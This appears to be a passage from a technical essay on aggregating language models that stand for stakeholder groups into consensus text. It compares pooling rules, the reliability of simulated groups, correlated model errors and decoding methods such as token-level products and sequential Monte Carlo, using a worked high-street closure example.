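Blair and Larson use a model's token probabilities to choose a consensus statement's words one at a time, so they also checked whether prompting the model with a view changes the probabilities of the relevant words. They wrote pairs of texts that differed in one place. One pair called for "less" or "more" strict background checks on gun buyers, then added an irrelevant sentence about a favourite colour. They compared the token probabilities with and without a profile that favoured stricter gun control. The difference in the profile's effect between the two texts was largest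 at the changed word, about two standard deviations above the average for all the words. Pairs about a vegetarian's dinner and a morning meal showed the same pattern.

This shows that a prompt can affect the relevant word without disturbing the whole text. But the measure ignores direction, so by itself it only shows where the profile matters. The test sentences also put the whole conflict into one word, but a real answer may offend a group by what it implies or leaves out.

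### Whether a model can speak for a group

The best results so far come from models of individuals. In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built models of 1,052 people, using interviews about their lives. People don't always answer the same survey the same way twice, so they compared each model's accuracy with how well the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Models given both interviews and survey answers were 86 per cent as accurate as the people themselves, compared with 74 per cent for models given only demographic facts. The difference supports building a group's model from what its members say rather than from their demographics.

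Giving a model a person's own account of their standards can make it worse at predicting their judgements. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small model score business proposals as each of nine experts did. With one tuning method, adding the criteria each expert had written down lowered accuracy for seven of the nine and raised it for one, compared with adding only the expert's background. Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' judgement is tacit, and that the written criteria may be later rationalisations.

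The experts also rescored some proposals after about three months. Only 37.5 per cent of the scores stayed the same, though the rest shifted by just one point. (The sample was probably small, since the reported shares are all exact eighths.) A one-point shift hardly affects an average, but it can reverse a judgement close to an acceptance threshold. The model did worst where the experts had to rely on outside knowledge or values. It matched their scores for technical validity 36 per cent of the time and for innovativeness 4 per cent. Judging whether a street closure is fair is probably more like judging innovativeness. The study tested one small model on a commercial subject, so it is better evidence of how hard it is to predict such judgements than of the best accuracy available.

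Tuning a model on a population's answers helps it match that population on new questions about similar subjects. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tuned a model with one billion parameters on American opinion surveys. On questions it had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from .22 to .13, where zero is a perfect match. Just flattening the original model's overconfident probabilities reduced the distance to .17, so much of the gain may have come from correcting confidence rather than learning opinions. The tuning carried over better to more closely related topics. It helped less in a separate test with short open-ended answers, where the tuned model still gave no answer that matched the public's on about 20 per cent of new questions.

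A model can also match the answers to each survey question separately and still misrepresent which views people hold together. This matters because a real text combines several positions. An answer might propose a weekend trial, exempt disabled drivers and fund the trial with higher parking charges, and whether residents accept it depends on their combination of views. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models each generate simulated people who answered 100 survey questions. They then measured how far real respondents' answers were from those of the nearest simulated person, concentrating on the respondents the simulation covered worst. A score of 1 means the simulated people were as close as another sample of real people would be.

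On American data from the World Values Survey, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer independently from the real totals, without trying to make one person's answers fit together, did better, at 1.16. That method had the advantage of using the real totals, and stronger models or longer answer histories sometimes matched it. But the people with the worst coverage are those with unusual combinations of views, and requiring everyone's acceptance is supposed to protect them.

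How well a model represents a stakeholder also depends on where its data come from and which model it is built on. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that personas built from data on other subjects rarely did better than basic demographic descriptions, largely because the data came from the wrong population. Assigning the personas accurately to the target groups improved the match substantially. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes experiments by Binz and colleagues in which models tuned as assistants predicted human behaviour worse than the untuned models they came from. Within one family of models, the gap grew with each generation. A developer who starts from an assistant model may therefore get better prose that represents the stakeholder less accurately.

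### Raters, scales and disagreement inside a group

Even with good data, developers have to decide whose ratings to collect and how to combine them. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested these decisions with 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each participant read five responses to prompts about gender and rated each response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Men rated the responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

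The researchers then tuned seven models on different versions of the ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than models tuned on men's, a difference of .035 on the study's scale. The treatment of the ratings had a larger effect. Using a five-point scale lowered toxicity by .242 compared with an untuned model, while reducing the same ratings to agree or disagree lowered it by .198. Differences between ways of handling disagreement were larger still:

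| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | .242 |
| Average the ratings | .229 |
| Take the majority's rating | .158 |
| Take one rater's rating | .146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | .039 |

The last row concerns which training examples to keep, so it is not evidence against requiring every stakeholder model to accept an output. Raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of the responses, so keeping only unanimous cases probably left little to learn from. Lower toxicity, as judged by another language model, also does not show that a model is faithful to a group. The study does show that two teams could start from the same people's ratings and build stakeholder models that behave quite differently.

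It also shows that people in the same demographic group can agree very little about toxicity. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement was .33 among conservatives, .39 among liberals, .38 among both women and men, .35 among White participants and .44 among Black participants. A single model of "conservatives" would have to represent people who often disagreed about the same response.

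A group's average rating doesn't show how many of its members accept a text. A mean of 3.5 out of 5 could come from a group in which half gave 3 and half gave 4, or from one in which half gave 2 and half gave 5. If 3 is the lowest tolerable rating, everyone in the first group accepts the text, but half of the second group rejects it. A stakeholder model should therefore predict the share of members who accept a text rather than their average opinion of it.

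The share still depends on where developers draw the group's boundary. Suppose group B consists of 60 residents and 40 shopkeepers, and 54 of the residents and 16 of the shopkeepers could live with the weekend trial. That is 70 per cent of the group, so the trial passes a threshold of one half. If the shopkeepers had their own model, the trial would fail, because only 40 per cent of them could live with it. Better predictions cannot settle which division is right. Developers could avoid drawing boundaries by modelling each person separately, but with thousands of people at least one model would probably reject almost any text.

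### Agreement among models with shared training

Stakeholder models that come from one reference model share most of what they learned. When all of them accept an output, their agreement may reflect the stakeholders' views or something the models all inherited from the reference model.

The effect of the models' errors depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models wrongly accepts one in ten of the texts that its group would reject. All three models would then accept one in a thousand of the texts that all three groups would reject if their mistakes were independent, and one in ten if their mistakes were identical.

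On factual questions, models with a common origin make very similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two versions of Llama, one built on the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer to 97 per cent of these questions. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so using better models will not necessarily prevent shared mistakes.

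In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how often four models from different developers were right when they separately gave the same answer. Their unanimous answers were right 99.5 per cent of the time on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 76.9 per cent of the time on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 70.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Some of the shared errors on GPQA occurred because every model applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use. Wrong answers coincide more easily on MMLU-Pro than on open mathematics problems because each question has at most ten options.

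Using models from different developers makes their errors less correlated, but perhaps not by much. In Liu's experiments, the correlation between errors was .68 for repeated answers from one model, .52 for models in the same family and .47 across families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked 15 models to estimate quantities, found strong correlations between their errors, with no clear difference between related and unrelated models. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of .74 to .82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar design as possible causes, but doesn't separate their effects.

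Getting a fact wrong is only analogous to misjudging a group's values. A science question has the same right answer whoever is asked, while a stakeholder model is wrong only if it misjudges what its own group would accept. The jury's models were also all meant to give the same answer, whereas stakeholder models have instructions or training that should make their answers differ. The figures of 77 and 70 per cent therefore cannot be used to estimate how often unanimous acceptance would be mistaken. Shared errors can still arise in the same way, however. If the reference model has learned that a certain kind of compromise sounds reasonable, every stakeholder model may accept it, including the model of a group that finds it insulting.

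Developers can look for such cases by challenging a model's answers with evidence against them. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studied a medical system that draws eight answers from one model. When all eight agreed from the start, they were wrong 13.4 per cent of the time on one set of exam questions and 79 per cent of the time on a set of expert-level ones. The researchers then had the system search for evidence against its unanimous answers and reconsider. The system changed 14 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the correct ones. A town could similarly show each stakeholder model its group's strongest objections to an output before counting the model's acceptance, although most of the wrong answers in the medical test did not change.

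The models' reasons may also help. Wang and colleagues treat conflicting reasons for the same medical answer as a warning sign. For values, matching reasons may be the warning sign, since groups that disagree would often accept a compromise for different reasons, and three models that give the same reason may only be repeating the reference model. The direct check is to show members of each group the outputs that every model accepts and count how many they would accept themselves.

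## Multiplying the models, taking the lowest score, or setting a bar

Even with accurate stakeholder models, a designer must still choose a rule for combining them. In the high-street example, whether the system favours leaving the street open or trying a weekend closure depends only on that rule. The main rules, apart from the threshold, belong to one mathematical family.

### One family of averages

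Chan and colleagues combine models with a generalised mean of their probabilities. If *n* stakeholder models have weights *w*ᵢ that add up to one, the combined probability of a text *y* is

Φ(*y*) = (*w*₁*p*₁(*y*)^*t* + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ(*y*)^*t*)^(1/*t*) / *Z*

Dividing by *Z* makes the combined probabilities sum to one. The designer chooses the power *t*. At *t* = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, or mixture. As *t* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. As *t* falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum rule, which uses only the lowest probability.

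Chan and colleagues prove that each rule gives the distribution closest to the models by its own measure of closeness. Two of these measures use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)), which generally changes value if *q* and *p* are swapped. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and large when *q* gives substantial probability to texts that are very improbable under *p*.

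| Power *t* | Rule | Before rescaling | What the rule minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mixture | *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ | Weighted average of KL(*p*ᵢ‖Φ) |
| 0 | Geometric mean | *p*₁^*w*₁ × … × *p*ₙ^*w*ₙ | Weighted average of KL(Φ‖*p*ᵢ) |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1 / (*w*₁/*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ/*p*ₙ) | Weighted average of Σ (Φ − *p*ᵢ)²/*p*ᵢ |
| −∞ | Minimum | Lowest *p*ᵢ | Largest ratio Φ/*p*ᵢ for any text and model |

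The geometric mean's measure is nearer to what unanimity requires, because it penalises producing a text that some model makes unlikely. The mixture's measure penalises leaving out a text that some model makes likely. *Information from coincidences* (2026) adds that the smallest average divergence the geometric mean can reach is −log *Z*, so *Z* measures agreement. *Z* is 1 for identical models, 0 for models with no text in common, and .57 for the three groups in the town.

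The minimum rule achieves the smallest *M* for which no output is more than *M* times as probable as it is in any group's model. For any such *M*, Φ(*y*) is at most *M* times the lowest probability that any model gives *y*. Adding this up over all outputs gives 1 ≤ *M* × overlap, where the overlap is the sum of those lowest probabilities. So *M* must be at least 1/overlap, and the minimum rule achieves exactly that. The town's overlap is .01 + .01 + .14 + .10 = .26, which makes *M* about 3.8. The mixture, by contrast, makes N (leave it open) 36 times as probable as it is in group A's model.

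With equal weights, the rules give these results:

| Answer | Mixture | Geometric mean | Product of experts | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: close the street | .25 | .12 | .02 | .04 |
| N: leave it open | .36 | .24 | .16 | .04 |
| T: weekend trial with a review | .21 | .35 | .52 | .54 |
| V: "all interests should be weighed" | .18 | .29 | .29 | .38 |

The product of experts multiplies the probabilities as they stand, while the geometric mean first raises each one to the power of one third. Both rank the answers in the same order, but the product exaggerates the differences between them.

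A threshold only sorts outputs into those that pass and those that fail. With a threshold of .05, T and V pass, since their minimum probabilities are .14 and .10. With a threshold of .15, nothing passes, because group B's model gives T only .14 and group A's gives V only .10. The system also needs a way to choose among the outputs that pass. If it draws from T and V in proportion to the reference model's probabilities, .05 and .45, it produces V, the vague answer, nine times out of ten. If it picks the output with the higher minimum probability, it produces T, the trial.

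Chan and colleagues compared the mixture, the product, the minimum and the maximum. They combined pairs of prompts or pairs of small models on tasks such as writing database queries, solving school mathematics problems and sorting words. The product and the minimum generally beat the mixture, which is only as accurate as the average of its members and so can never beat the better one. The minimum did best overall when they combined two prompts. These tasks have right answers, on which two competent models tend to agree while their mistakes differ, but groups with conflicting values have no comparable reason to agree.

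### What a zero does

If one model gives a text a probability of zero, every rule from the geometric mean downwards also gives it zero. The geometric mean and the product do so because they multiply by that zero. For a negative *t*, zero raised to the power *t* is infinite, so the sum is infinite, and raising it to the negative power 1/*t* gives zero. When *t* is positive, a zero adds nothing to the sum, so the text can still score above zero if another model gives it a positive probability.

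Language models hardly ever give an exact zero, because their last step gives every token some positive probability. How a rule treats very small numbers therefore matters more than how it treats zeros. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two forecasters who assign an event probabilities of .001 and .5. Their equally weighted geometric mean, after rescaling, is about .03, whereas their average is about .25. The geometric mean's strong pull toward the smaller number is useful if that number reflects a serious objection, but the pull is just as strong if it reflects an unusual wording or an overconfident model.

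The rules also break down if every text gets a zero from at least one model, because the combined probabilities are then all zero and can't be rescaled to sum to one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, avoid this by allowing only opinions that give every possibility a positive probability.

### Logarithmic opinion pools

Statisticians studied these formulas as ways to combine expert opinions long before language models existed. They call the mixture the linear pool and the geometric mean the logarithmic pool. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the early work. Both pools give an outcome zero probability if every expert does, but only the logarithmic pool does so when just one expert does.

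The main argument for the logarithmic pool is that, when its weights sum to one, experts can update on shared evidence before or after pooling their opinions and get the same result. This assumes they agree on how strongly the evidence supports each possibility. Statisticians call a pool with this property externally Bayesian, and Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) that, under certain technical conditions, no other pool has it. The property holds because the shared evidence multiplies every opinion by the same factor *L*(*y*). Pooling raises each copy of that factor to its expert's weight and multiplies the results, which gives back the original factor: *L*^*w*₁ × … × *L*^*w*ₙ = *L*.

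The simplest kind of evidence rules out a possibility. Suppose a court decides that the town may not leave the high street as it is, which rules out N. If the system averages the original models and then deletes N, the most probable answer is P, at .39. If it deletes N from each model, rescales the models and then averages them, the most probable answer is T, at .38. The order of deleting and averaging therefore decides whether the mixture favours closing the street. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that with the logarithmic pool, deleting a possibility leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, so the order makes no difference.

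The minimum rule and the threshold lack this consistency when they use raw probabilities. Once each model drops N and rescales, group B's probability for the trial rises from .14 to .47, because B's favourite answer no longer takes up most of the total. The trial then passes the .15 threshold, which nothing passed before, although nobody in the town has changed their mind about it. This is another reason to prefer an approval score for each text, which need not depend on what else is available.

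The logarithmic pool has its own weakness, because merging possibilities before pooling can give a different result from merging them afterwards. Suppose the town only wants to know whether there will be some kind of closure, which covers both P and T. The mixture gives .46 whether the designer adds the probabilities of P and T before or after pooling. The product of experts gives .87 if they are added before and .54 if they are added after. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula is consistent in both ways, though simply following one expert would be an exception.

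This matters for language models because one idea can be phrased in many ways. Group A's model might put its probability on "a weekend trial" while B's puts it on "a pilot closure on Saturdays and Sundays". If the models are multiplied text by text, the product is low for both phrasings, even though they express the same idea. Merging paraphrases before multiplying would fix this, but someone must then decide which texts mean the same thing.

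The theory of opinion pools also has a different aim from the proposal for unanimous acceptance. Dietrich and List distinguish epistemic reasons for a pool, which concern using evidence well, from procedural reasons, which concern representing people fairly. They find epistemic support for geometric and multiplicative pooling, but think the linear pool can be justified only procedurally. A stakeholder model represents what a group values, so the epistemic argument for multiplication doesn't automatically support multiplying stakeholder models. The proposal's argument is that multiplication prevents one enthusiastic group from getting an output accepted on its own, which is true only up to a point.

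### Why the product maximises a total

Developers often tune a model to score highly with a particular group while keeping it close to the reference model. In the usual version, the tuned model *p*ᵢ is the distribution *p* that maximises

(average of *r*ᵢ under *p*) − β KL(*p*‖*p*₀)

Here *r*ᵢ(*y*) is group *i*'s score for a text, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model near the reference model. The solution is

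*p*ᵢ(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*ᵢ(*y*)/β) / *Z*ᵢ

Substituting this formula into the objective gives β log *Z*ᵢ − β KL(*p*‖*p*ᵢ), which is largest when *p* and *p*ᵢ are identical. The stakeholder model is therefore the reference model "tilted" towards texts that the group scores highly.

The weighted geometric mean of several such models follows directly. Since the weights sum to one, the copies of *p*₀ combine into a single *p*₀, and multiplying the exponentials adds their exponents:

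*p*₁(*y*)^*w*₁ × … × *p*ₙ(*y*)^*w*ₙ ∝ *p*₀(*y*) exp((*w*₁*r*₁(*y*) + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ(*y*))/β)

The symbol ∝ means "equal apart from rescaling". The right-hand side is the model that developers would get by tuning the reference model on the weighted total of the groups' scores. So the geometric mean maximises that total minus the same penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use this result to avoid retraining. They tune one model for each objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and combine the models' probabilities using weights the user chooses. A rule that trades one objective against another suits this purpose. With three equally weighted objectives, the method achieved 12.8 per cent more overall reward than averaging the models' parameters.

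When people have conflicting values, multiplying their models lets one group's gain outweigh another's loss. Suppose a fourth group with the same views as group B joins the high-street system. The product now makes N the most probable answer, at .50, ahead of the trial at .31, although A's model still gives N only .01. A's model makes the trial 19 times as probable as N. But the two B models each make N 5 times as probable as the trial, and C's makes it 1.2 times as probable, so together they favor N by a factor of 30. The minimum rule gives the same result as before, because a second copy of B cannot change the lowest probability.

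Only a probability of exactly zero, or a score of minus infinity, can't be outweighed by the other models' scores. The product of experts is therefore not a unanimity rule for ordinary language models. A very low score from one model is hard to override, but enough support from the others will override it.

Under the same substitution, the minimum rule tilts the reference model by the lowest of the groups' log-ratios, log(*p*ᵢ(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)), so a high score from one group cannot make up for a low score from another. Finite negative powers give rules between multiplying the models and taking the minimum, and low scores gain influence as the power falls.

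Even the minimum rule doesn't quite require unanimity, because it always produces a distribution. In the high-street example, rescaling gives P and N a probability of .04 each. If every group detested every output, the rescaled probabilities would still sum to one, so only a threshold can reject all the outputs.

This derivation also covers stakeholder models made by prompting, since a designer can define *r*ᵢ as β times the log-ratio for any model. But then the "score" only restates a difference in probabilities and may have little to do with how much the group would gain or lose.

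### Counting the reference model once

A plain product doesn't use weights that sum to one, and this causes a problem that the geometric mean avoids. Multiplying *n* tilted models gives

*p*₁(*y*) × … × *p*ₙ(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^*n* exp((*r*₁(*y*) + … + *r*ₙ(*y*))/β)

The reference model now counts *n* times. Suppose the three stakeholder models were exact copies of the reference model, and so contained no information about the groups. The combined model should then match the reference model, with a probability of .45 for the vague answer and .05 for the trial. The plain product instead gives probabilities of .72 and .001. It makes whatever was already common in the reference model's output more common, in style as well as content.

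The correction is to divide by the reference model *n* − 1 times:

*p*₁(*y*) × … × *p*ₙ(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)^(*n*−1)

Dietrich and List derive the same formula for experts who start from a shared opinion and then each receive private evidence. Multiplying their final opinions counts the shared starting opinion once for every expert, so the formula divides out the extra copies. In the high-street example, this correction raises the trial's probability from .52 to .97 and lowers the vague answer's from .29 to less than .01.

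The corrected product is far more decisive than the geometric mean, which gives the trial .35. Both count the reference model once, but the corrected product adds the groups' scores instead of averaging them, so with three groups its tilt is three times as strong. Dietrich and List's justification for the corrected product depends on separate evidence. If several climate experts each give an event a probability of .9 from different data, the combined evidence supports a figure above .9, but if they all used the same data, .9 is right.

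This argument doesn't establish how decisive a combination of the values of groups A, B and C should be, because the groups aren't reporting separate evidence about a single fact. A designer can choose the strength of the tilt by giving each model an exponent *a*ᵢ. Multiplying the product by *p*₀ raised to the power 1 − (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ) then always leaves exactly one copy of the reference model.

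### Nash welfare multiplies something else

Nash welfare, the product of the groups' expected satisfactions, looks similar to a product of experts but can favour quite different outputs. Let *q* be a lottery, which gives each output a probability, and let *u*ᵢ(*y*) be group *i*'s satisfaction with output *y*. Nash welfare is

(Σ *q*(*y*)*u*₁(*y*)) × … × (Σ *q*(*y*)*u*ₙ(*y*))

This formula averages each group's satisfaction over the whole lottery, then multiplies the averages. A product of experts multiplies the groups' scores for each output separately, so a group's satisfaction with one output cannot make up for its dissatisfaction with another.

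In the high-street example, suppose that each model's probabilities measure its group's satisfaction. The lottery with the highest Nash welfare gives N with probability .65 and P with probability .35, and never gives the trial. The expected satisfactions of A, B and C are about .25, .46 and .25, and their product is .029. Always recommending the trial gives .19, .14 and .30, with a product of .008. The lottery treats the groups well on average, but whichever answer the town receives, either A's or B's model gives it a probability of only .01. Nash welfare over lotteries therefore suits a system that handles many separate questions better than one that settles a single shared decision.

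Levine and colleagues' formula multiplies the groups' gains from one arrangement. It has no lottery but still differs from a product of experts, where the probabilities are exponentials of scores, so multiplying them adds the scores. If the scores are the gains, a product of experts would make a text with gains of 3, 3 and 3 as likely as one with gains of 8, 1 and 0, provided the reference model made the two texts equally likely. Levine and colleagues' formula favours the text with equal gains.

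### Choosing the best worst case from a sample

*Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment* (Yoon, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies the minimum rule to scores instead of probabilities. The system draws *K* responses from a language model, scores each one with every group's or criterion's scorer, and returns the response whose lowest score is highest. The method needs no weights for the groups or criteria, and Yoon and colleagues propose it for cases where nobody knows how much different users care about each criterion.

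The system can only choose from the responses it draws. The reference model gives the weekend trial a probability of .05, so with 16 draws the trial has a 56 per cent chance of appearing. If the system scores responses by their log-ratios, it picks the trial whenever the trial appears, and otherwise almost always picks the vague answer. It will return a response even when every response is terrible for somebody, unless the designer adds a threshold.

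A later method protects the worst-off group on average. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) seek the distribution that maximises the lowest expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They treat this as a game in which one player chooses the distribution and an opponent chooses the weights that minimise its weighted total of expected scores. For any weights, the best distribution is the reference model tilted by the weighted total of the scores, as in the geometric mean. Solving the game sets the weights, which tend to equalise the groups' expected scores. If the penalty is weak, most of the weight can fall on a single group.

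In tests with up to ten objectives, this method achieved higher worst-case scores than the alternatives Son and colleagues compared it with. But the objectives were qualities such as safety and helpfulness, which one response can often combine.

When groups disagree, protecting the worst-off group on average can differ from protecting it in each response. Suppose two groups give response X scores of 10 and 0, response Y scores of 0 and 10, and response Z scores of 4 and 4. Yoon and colleagues' rule picks Z because its lowest score is 4. Alternating between X and Y gives each group a higher expected score, 5. If the reference model makes X and Y equally likely, the opponent's best weights are one half each. X and Y then each have a weighted score of 5 and Z has 4, so Son and colleagues' procedure picks X or Y, and one group gets a response it scores at zero. Yoon and colleagues' earlier, simpler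 rule is therefore better for unanimous acceptance.

### Weights

In the theory of opinion pools, weights usually reflect how reliable the experts are. *Combining probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) describes ways to choose the weights. A statistician can choose weights that make the combined opinion as spread out as possible, though there may be no single best answer. Choosing weights that bring the combined opinion as close as possible to all the experts' opinions does give a single combined opinion. Statisticians can also learn the weights from data, by giving more weight to experts whose opinions fit what happened.

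Learning the weights from outcomes makes little sense for the high street, because no later event will show that A's values were more reliable than B's. The weights are therefore a moral choice, for instance between counting each group equally and counting each resident equally. This choice can decide the result. If A and C have equal weights and B has more than about 46 per cent of the total weight, the geometric mean favours N over the trial.

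The minimum rule and the threshold avoid this choice, but they make another by giving a group of 50 residents as much power to lower an output's score as a group of 5,000. When each model counts equally in a product, splitting a group in two changes its total weight, but under the minimum rule the split matters only if the new groups have different views.

### Whether groups' scores can be compared

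Adding scores or taking the lowest one assumes that a score of 2 from A's scorer means roughly the same as a 2 from B's. *DARC* (2026) gives good reason to doubt this. It tests a method for choosing among sampled responses and uses three scorers from different developers. Their scales differ so much that the paper reports only how far each scorer's results moved from its own baseline.

Besides the choice of units, a model's scores depend on which alternatives the developers used in the comparisons it learned from. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a scorer with unlimited comparison data, free to give each response any score, ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If the developers compared responses mostly with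 poor alternatives for group A and with excellent ones for group B, a mediocre answer could score well with A and badly with B even if both groups felt the same about it.

The rules differ in which of these faults can distort their results. The table shows what happens when a developer changes all of one group's scores though the group's views haven't changed.

| Rule | Adding 5 to one group's scores | Doubling one group's scores |
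|---|---|---|
| Weighted total (geometric mean of tilted models) | No effect | Doubles the group's weight |
| Lowest score | Can change the result | Can change the result |
| Nash welfare | Can change the result | No effect |
| Separate threshold, moved in the same way | No effect | No effect |

Doubling a model's scores is the same as halving β, so tuning a model harder gives its group more influence over a product of models. Overconfidence has a similar effect, because a model that concentrates its probability on fewer answers can give its group more influence than another group with equally strong views. Requiring each model's probabilities to sum to one removes the effect of adding a constant to its scores, but it doesn't remove this imbalance.

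The threshold is the only one of these rules that doesn't require comparing groups, as long as each group has its own threshold. For example, a threshold of acceptance by two thirds of a group's members means the same for A as for B. But it doesn't account for how badly an output would affect the remaining third.

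## How text is generated from the combined models

A rule for combining models can score any finished text, but the town's system also has to write one. Language models write one token at a time, so the system has to choose each token based on how well the texts it could lead to would score. For most rules, the system can't calculate this exactly.

### Token-level and text-level products

The mixture is easy to sample because one randomly chosen model can write the whole text. The product can't be sampled this way, but Hinton's method samples from it exactly by having all the models write texts until they happen to write the same one. In the high-street example, which has only four possible texts, the three models would match about once in 65 attempts. Models writing whole paragraphs would almost never match.

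The token-level product is a faster method. At each step, the system multiplies the models' probabilities for every possible next token, rescales the results to sum to one, and draws a token. The text-level product multiplies the probabilities of whole texts and rescales only once. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose the models write P as "The council should close the street" and N as "The council should leave the street open", the trial answer begins "A weekend trial", and the vague answer begins "All interests". The four answers have the same probabilities as before.

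| Answer | Text-level product | Token-level product |
|---|---|---|
| P: close the street | .02 | .09 |
| N: leave it open | .16 | .85 |
| T: weekend trial with a review | .52 | .04 |
| V: "all interests should be weighed" | .29 | .02 |

All three models give the opening "The council should" a high probability, because each can continue it with an answer its group likes. The token-level product therefore almost always chooses this opening. It must then continue with "close" or "leave", and at least one model gives each of these a very low probability. Rescaling hides this by making the two probabilities sum to one again. As a result, the system produces N 85 per cent of the time, although group A's model gives N a probability of only .01.

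The result depends entirely on the wording. If P and T both began with "Close", and N and V began with different words, the token-level product would give the trial .84.

To choose an opening correctly, the system would have to multiply the models' probabilities for each finished text, then add up the products for all the texts with that opening. For "The council should", the total is .0028. But a language model supplies only its own total for an opening, and multiplying the three models' totals gives .20, which is 72 times too high. The correct total is easy to find with four texts, but a real opening has infinitely many possible continuations, so the system can only estimate the total.

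### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues compared the token-level and text-level products using their two GPT-2 prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They used the token-level product to find 200 completions, then scored each one with both products. Relative to the text-level product, the token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The word "a" is a likely continuation of both prompts, so the token-level product favours it before it is clear whether the completion will name a physicist who is also an author.

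As a check, they scored the same completions with a third prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". The scores from this prompt had a correlation of .958 with the text-level scores and .090 with the token-level scores, a correlation that could easily be chance.

This was a small demonstration with one pair of prompts, an old model and very short completions. It also had a convenient standard of comparison. A designer could write a similar prompt for text that groups A and B would both accept, but the result would be the reference model's estimate of a compromise, a poor standard for judging the product.

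### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that develops several drafts at once and shifts computation towards the promising ones, gives a better approximation. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) applies it to "prompt intersection", the task of finding texts that are likely under several prompts.

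They use a simpler task to show why the system needs some way to penalise a draft once it turns out to be hard to continue. The task is to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. A system that only blocks tokens as they break the rule can write "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and get stuck, because "mortg" already has five letters and no acceptable ending.

Chan and colleagues' version works as follows:

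1. The system starts several empty drafts with equal weights.
2. It extends each draft by one token, drawn from the token-level product.
3. It multiplies each draft's weight by the sum, over all possible next tokens, of the models' multiplied probabilities. The token-level product loses this sum when it rescales. A small sum means that the models agree on no next token.
4. If a few drafts hold most of the weight, the system draws a new set from the existing drafts in proportion to their weights. This copies promising drafts, drops poor ones and makes the weights equal again.
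5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every draft is finished, then picks one in proportion to its weight.

In the high-street example, about 94 of 100 drafts would begin "The council should", 4 would begin the weekend-trial answer and 2 the vague answer. The sum is only .014 for each of the 94 drafts when they reach "close" or "leave", and 1 for each of the others. The system then draws a new set, in which about 52 of the 100 drafts are the weekend-trial answer, 29 are the vague answer and 18 begin "The council should". The text-level product requires these proportions.

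The method approaches the text-level product as the number of drafts grows, but it can only copy drafts it already has. With ten drafts, there is a 55 per cent chance that all of them begin "The council should", in which case reweighting cannot recover the trial. Lew and colleagues reduce this risk by extending each draft in several ways and limiting duplicate copies. A simpler method reweights finished texts without copying any. Chan and colleagues cite a result showing that the number of texts this method needs grows exponentially with the divergence between the target distribution and the one it draws from. Groups in sharp conflict may therefore need many more drafts than groups that mostly agree.

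Sequential Monte Carlo also samples texts instead of searching for the single most probable one, which avoids a bias towards short texts. Lew and colleagues found that a thorough search for the most probable continuation of "The Fed says" returned just "no". The model gave "no" a probability of only about one in 125,000, but each longer continuation was even less probable, because the probability of longer continuations is spread over so many wordings.

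The weights have another use. Their average estimates the text-level product's rescaling total, which is small when the models agree on little.

### Models with different tokens

The steps above assume that all the models divide text into the same tokens, but models from different developers usually don't. One might treat "street" as a single token while another splits it into "str" and "eet", so there is no common next token whose probabilities the system could multiply.

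Chan and colleagues solve this by working with bytes, the small units in which computers store text. Different sequences of tokens can spell the same string of bytes, so a model's probability for the string is the sum of its probabilities for all those sequences. In practice, the system tracks only the most likely sequences. It then runs the same procedure byte by byte, which takes many more steps because most tokens contain several bytes.

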